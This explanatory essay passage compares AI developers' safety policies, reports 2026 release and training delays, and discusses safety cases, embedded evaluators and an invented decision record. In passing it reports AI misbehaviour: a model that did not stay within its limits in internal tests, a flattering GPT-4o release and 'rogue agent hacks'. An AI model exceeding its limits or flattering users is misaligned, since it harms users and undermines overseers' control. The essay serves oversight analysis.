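The footnote in Anthropic's old policy was a competitor clause, which lets a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. These clauses differ in what the company does by default and in what would make it do something else.

| Clause | Default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The safeguards in its policy | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
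| Anthropic, 2024 | The safeguards in its policy | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The safeguards in its framework | A competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without similar protection |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Roughly its existing safeguards | Strong evidence that every leading competitor has contained the risk, or clear evidence that Anthropic is well ahead |

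The default matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under its 2024 clause, Anthropic would have kept its stricter safeguards until it had a reason to lower them. Under the 2026 version, it keeps the weaker safeguards until it has strong evidence about its competitors. That evidence will often be missing because companies guard their security arrangements closely.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause, since blocks achieve less when criminals can use a rival's model but hinder honest users just as much. The danger is that several companies use the same excuse. Suppose three developers' blocks stop 99%, 97% and 90% of attacks, and each may relax its blocks as long as they stay slightly better than the next company's. All three could end up near 90%, and the first two could still truthfully claim to be more careful than a competitor.

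OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase partly protects against this, but each step in a series of small ones can look harmless on its own.

Anthropic also has a clause that works in the other direction. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. This should spread cheap improvements through the industry, but it won't do much for the expensive ones, which companies are most tempted to skip.

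### Two decisions to hold back

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without clearly having to.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September it halted the rollout because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

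OpenAI's framework may have required this decision. It requires safeguards for any model with high hacking ability, and GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as capable as the original Astra. If the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards inadequate, the rule would have blocked release. But KTVU reports that the company described balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like judgement. Either way, researchers' worries seem to have had more influence than in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' unease.

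On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so there was no model to release yet, although some headlines described a pause in its release.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists two further restrictions from Amodei's essay. Anthropic had held back general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and limited internal use of one model until it did more tests. Accounts differ on whether the hold on releases had ended. Scripps News describes it as still in force, although Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Smaller-scale research continued,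 and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time.

No published rule seems to have required Anthropic to delay its next model. The competitor clause in its policy can require a delay, but Amodei does not appear to have relied on either of the clause's conditions. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training the next generation. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security work, and the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

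Ending the delay is also a matter of judgement. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders don't know what would satisfy him.

### What restraint tells outsiders about the next decision

Outsiders can learn more about a company's priorities from its decision to hold back a release when holding back does more harm to its business. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to put safety or business first, and that a safety-first company would hold back 90% of the time in a case like this. If holding back would hurt the business so much that a business-first company would do it only 10% of the time, seeing the company hold back should raise the outsider's confidence that it puts safety first from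 50% to 90%. If a business-first company would hold back half the time, because doing so also helps its reputation, that confidence should rise only to 64%.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend, so the delay may not explain the whole rise. Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise, but the next chief executive who considers a delay will remember it.

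A six-week delay also matters less when a company is moving quickly. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that tests models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, an improvement that used to take a year takes six months, or seven and a half months with the delay.

An outsider can also look at a developer's pattern of decisions, which is better evidence than a single decision. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in the summer. But the public hears about restraint because companies announce it, and rarely hears about launches that went ahead over somebody's objections.

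So it seems that both companies will sometimes accept a delay for the sake of safety. It is much harder to say whether either would accept a six-month delay with a competitor about to launch. Outsiders would learn more from a rule that a company couldn't easily change, even if the company had never had to follow it.

### Judgement with published reasons

A company can keep the freedom to judge each case and agree to explain how it decided. It can explain this in several ways, which reveal different information.

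One is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the flaw-finding model in the earlier example, the main claim might be that offering it to everyone will cause at most 40 break-ins a year. The writers would support this with evidence for smaller claims, perhaps that the blocks stop nearly all harmful requests, that monitoring catches most people who get past them, and that owners repair most flaws before criminals can use them. A careful reader would notice that the last claim is false for the clinics, whose old software nobody maintains. Readers can see from the safety case how the writers arrived at 40 break-ins, though it can't show that this number is acceptable.

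A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe. AI developers run a similar risk whenever the people writing the safety case already expect the model to launch.

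Anthropic now prefers arguments of this kind to fixed lists of safeguards, which it found "overly rigid". But it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

The European Union's code of practice takes a step in that direction by requiring developers that sign its safety chapter to tell the EU's AI Office why the risk is justified, how they decided to go ahead, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine their justification. The conditions are especially useful because officials can check for them after the launch. Developers need only publish summaries for the public, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

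Under the February version of Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive its Risk Reports with almost nothing removed, and comment publicly on whether the reasoning is sound and the redactions are fair. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. A reviewer may tell readers that a redacted passage matters to her disagreement with the company, but she may not reveal the confidential information in it, so readers have to take her word that it matters.

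To estimate Anthropic's pace, outside researchers from METR looked at internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that much of the speed-up came from AI itself, which a review of one model at a time could easily miss. But the estimate doesn't show whether a particular release was justified, and the work depended on Anthropic choosing to invite METR.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like its employees', and OpenAI promised the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators should be able to check whether staff follow safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training.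 They could therefore notice if an engineer loosened a model's blocks after an outside test, which someone reading only the final report would probably miss.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi called the commitment excellent but thought companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. He also worried that a developer could game its risk reports, and that tests and audits might have no consequences. The last worry applies to every arrangement here, because publishing reasons can embarrass a company but doesn't stop a launch unless somebody has the power to act on them.

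A company could also record who disagreed. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, so readers can tell a 5–4 decision from a unanimous one. At Anthropic, internal reviewers' comments on each Risk Report go to the board and the trust, and staff can report violations anonymously. Dissent therefore reaches more senior people than it did at NASA, but it doesn't automatically reach the public. Some employees would be less candid if they expected their objections to be made public. Publishing the number of objectors and their reasons, without names, would avoid most of that problem.

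### A decision record for the flaw-finding model

All this could fit on one page. In the invented record below, the chief executive decides to offer the model from the earlier example to everyone, with blocks on harmful requests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer the model to everyone from 1 March, with blocks. Keep the weights private. |
| Decided by | Joan Petrie, chief executive, on 20 February. The safety committee recommended release by four votes to one. |
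| Options rejected | *Withhold it:* the flaws would remain, and we expect a competitor to sell a similar model by June. *Vetted partners only:* small security teams would have to wait. *Publish the weights:* we could never take them back. |
| Tradeoff accepted | We expect to prevent 200 break-ins over the next year and cause 40. I accept this only because we will pay for repairs at any clinic that asks. |
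| Who bears the risk | Mostly small clinics with old software that nobody maintains. They get none of our revenue. We asked two clinic associations, and one objected. |
| Weakest evidence | The estimate of 40. We tested the blocks on 50 old programs, but there are thousands. |
| Dissent | One committee member would give the clinics three months to make repairs before we release the model to everyone. |
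| Out of scope | Extra work for volunteers who maintain free software. Ines Duarte, head of developer support, has this question and will publish a plan before launch. |
| What would reverse it | Ten reported break-ins in a month at organisations without security staff, or any loosening of the blocks that an outside tester hasn't checked. The duty manager must then suspend public access within a day. Only the chief executive may restore it, and she must publish her reasons. |

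Petrie used her judgement to release the model, but the last row is a binding rule. She wrote it before the company had earned anything from the model, and the duty manager can follow it without her permission. Combining judgement with a binding rule in this way suits a model on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. It would be useless for published weights, which can't be withdrawn, so a decision to publish them needs stricter conditions beforehand.

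Forty break-ins a year is an average of 3.3 a month. If they happen independently, a limit of five in a month would have a 96% chance of suspending the model at some point in the year, even if the forecast was exactly right. Petrie would soon look for ways around it. With the limit of ten, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. Real break-ins come in clusters because criminals copy each other, so the true chance is higher, but a cluster is probably a good reason to suspend the model anyway.

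Under this record, the engineer's change to the blocks in the earlier story would have suspended the model until somebody retested the blocks. If everyone had overlooked the change, suspending the model after the tenth of the 40 break-ins, about two weeks in, might have spared most of the other 30 clinics. That assumes the clinics reported the attacks promptly. Many wouldn't know which tool the criminals had used, so the company would have to tell them what to look for and whom to call.

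Petrie could publish nearly all of this. She might leave out which old programs are easiest to attack, but she has no security reason to hide who made the decision, what she gave up or who might be harmed by it. Her lawyers would probably dislike the row about the clinics because it shows that the company foresaw the harm. But it also shows that the company asked the people at risk and offered to pay for repairs, which would look much better in court than a file with no mention of those people.
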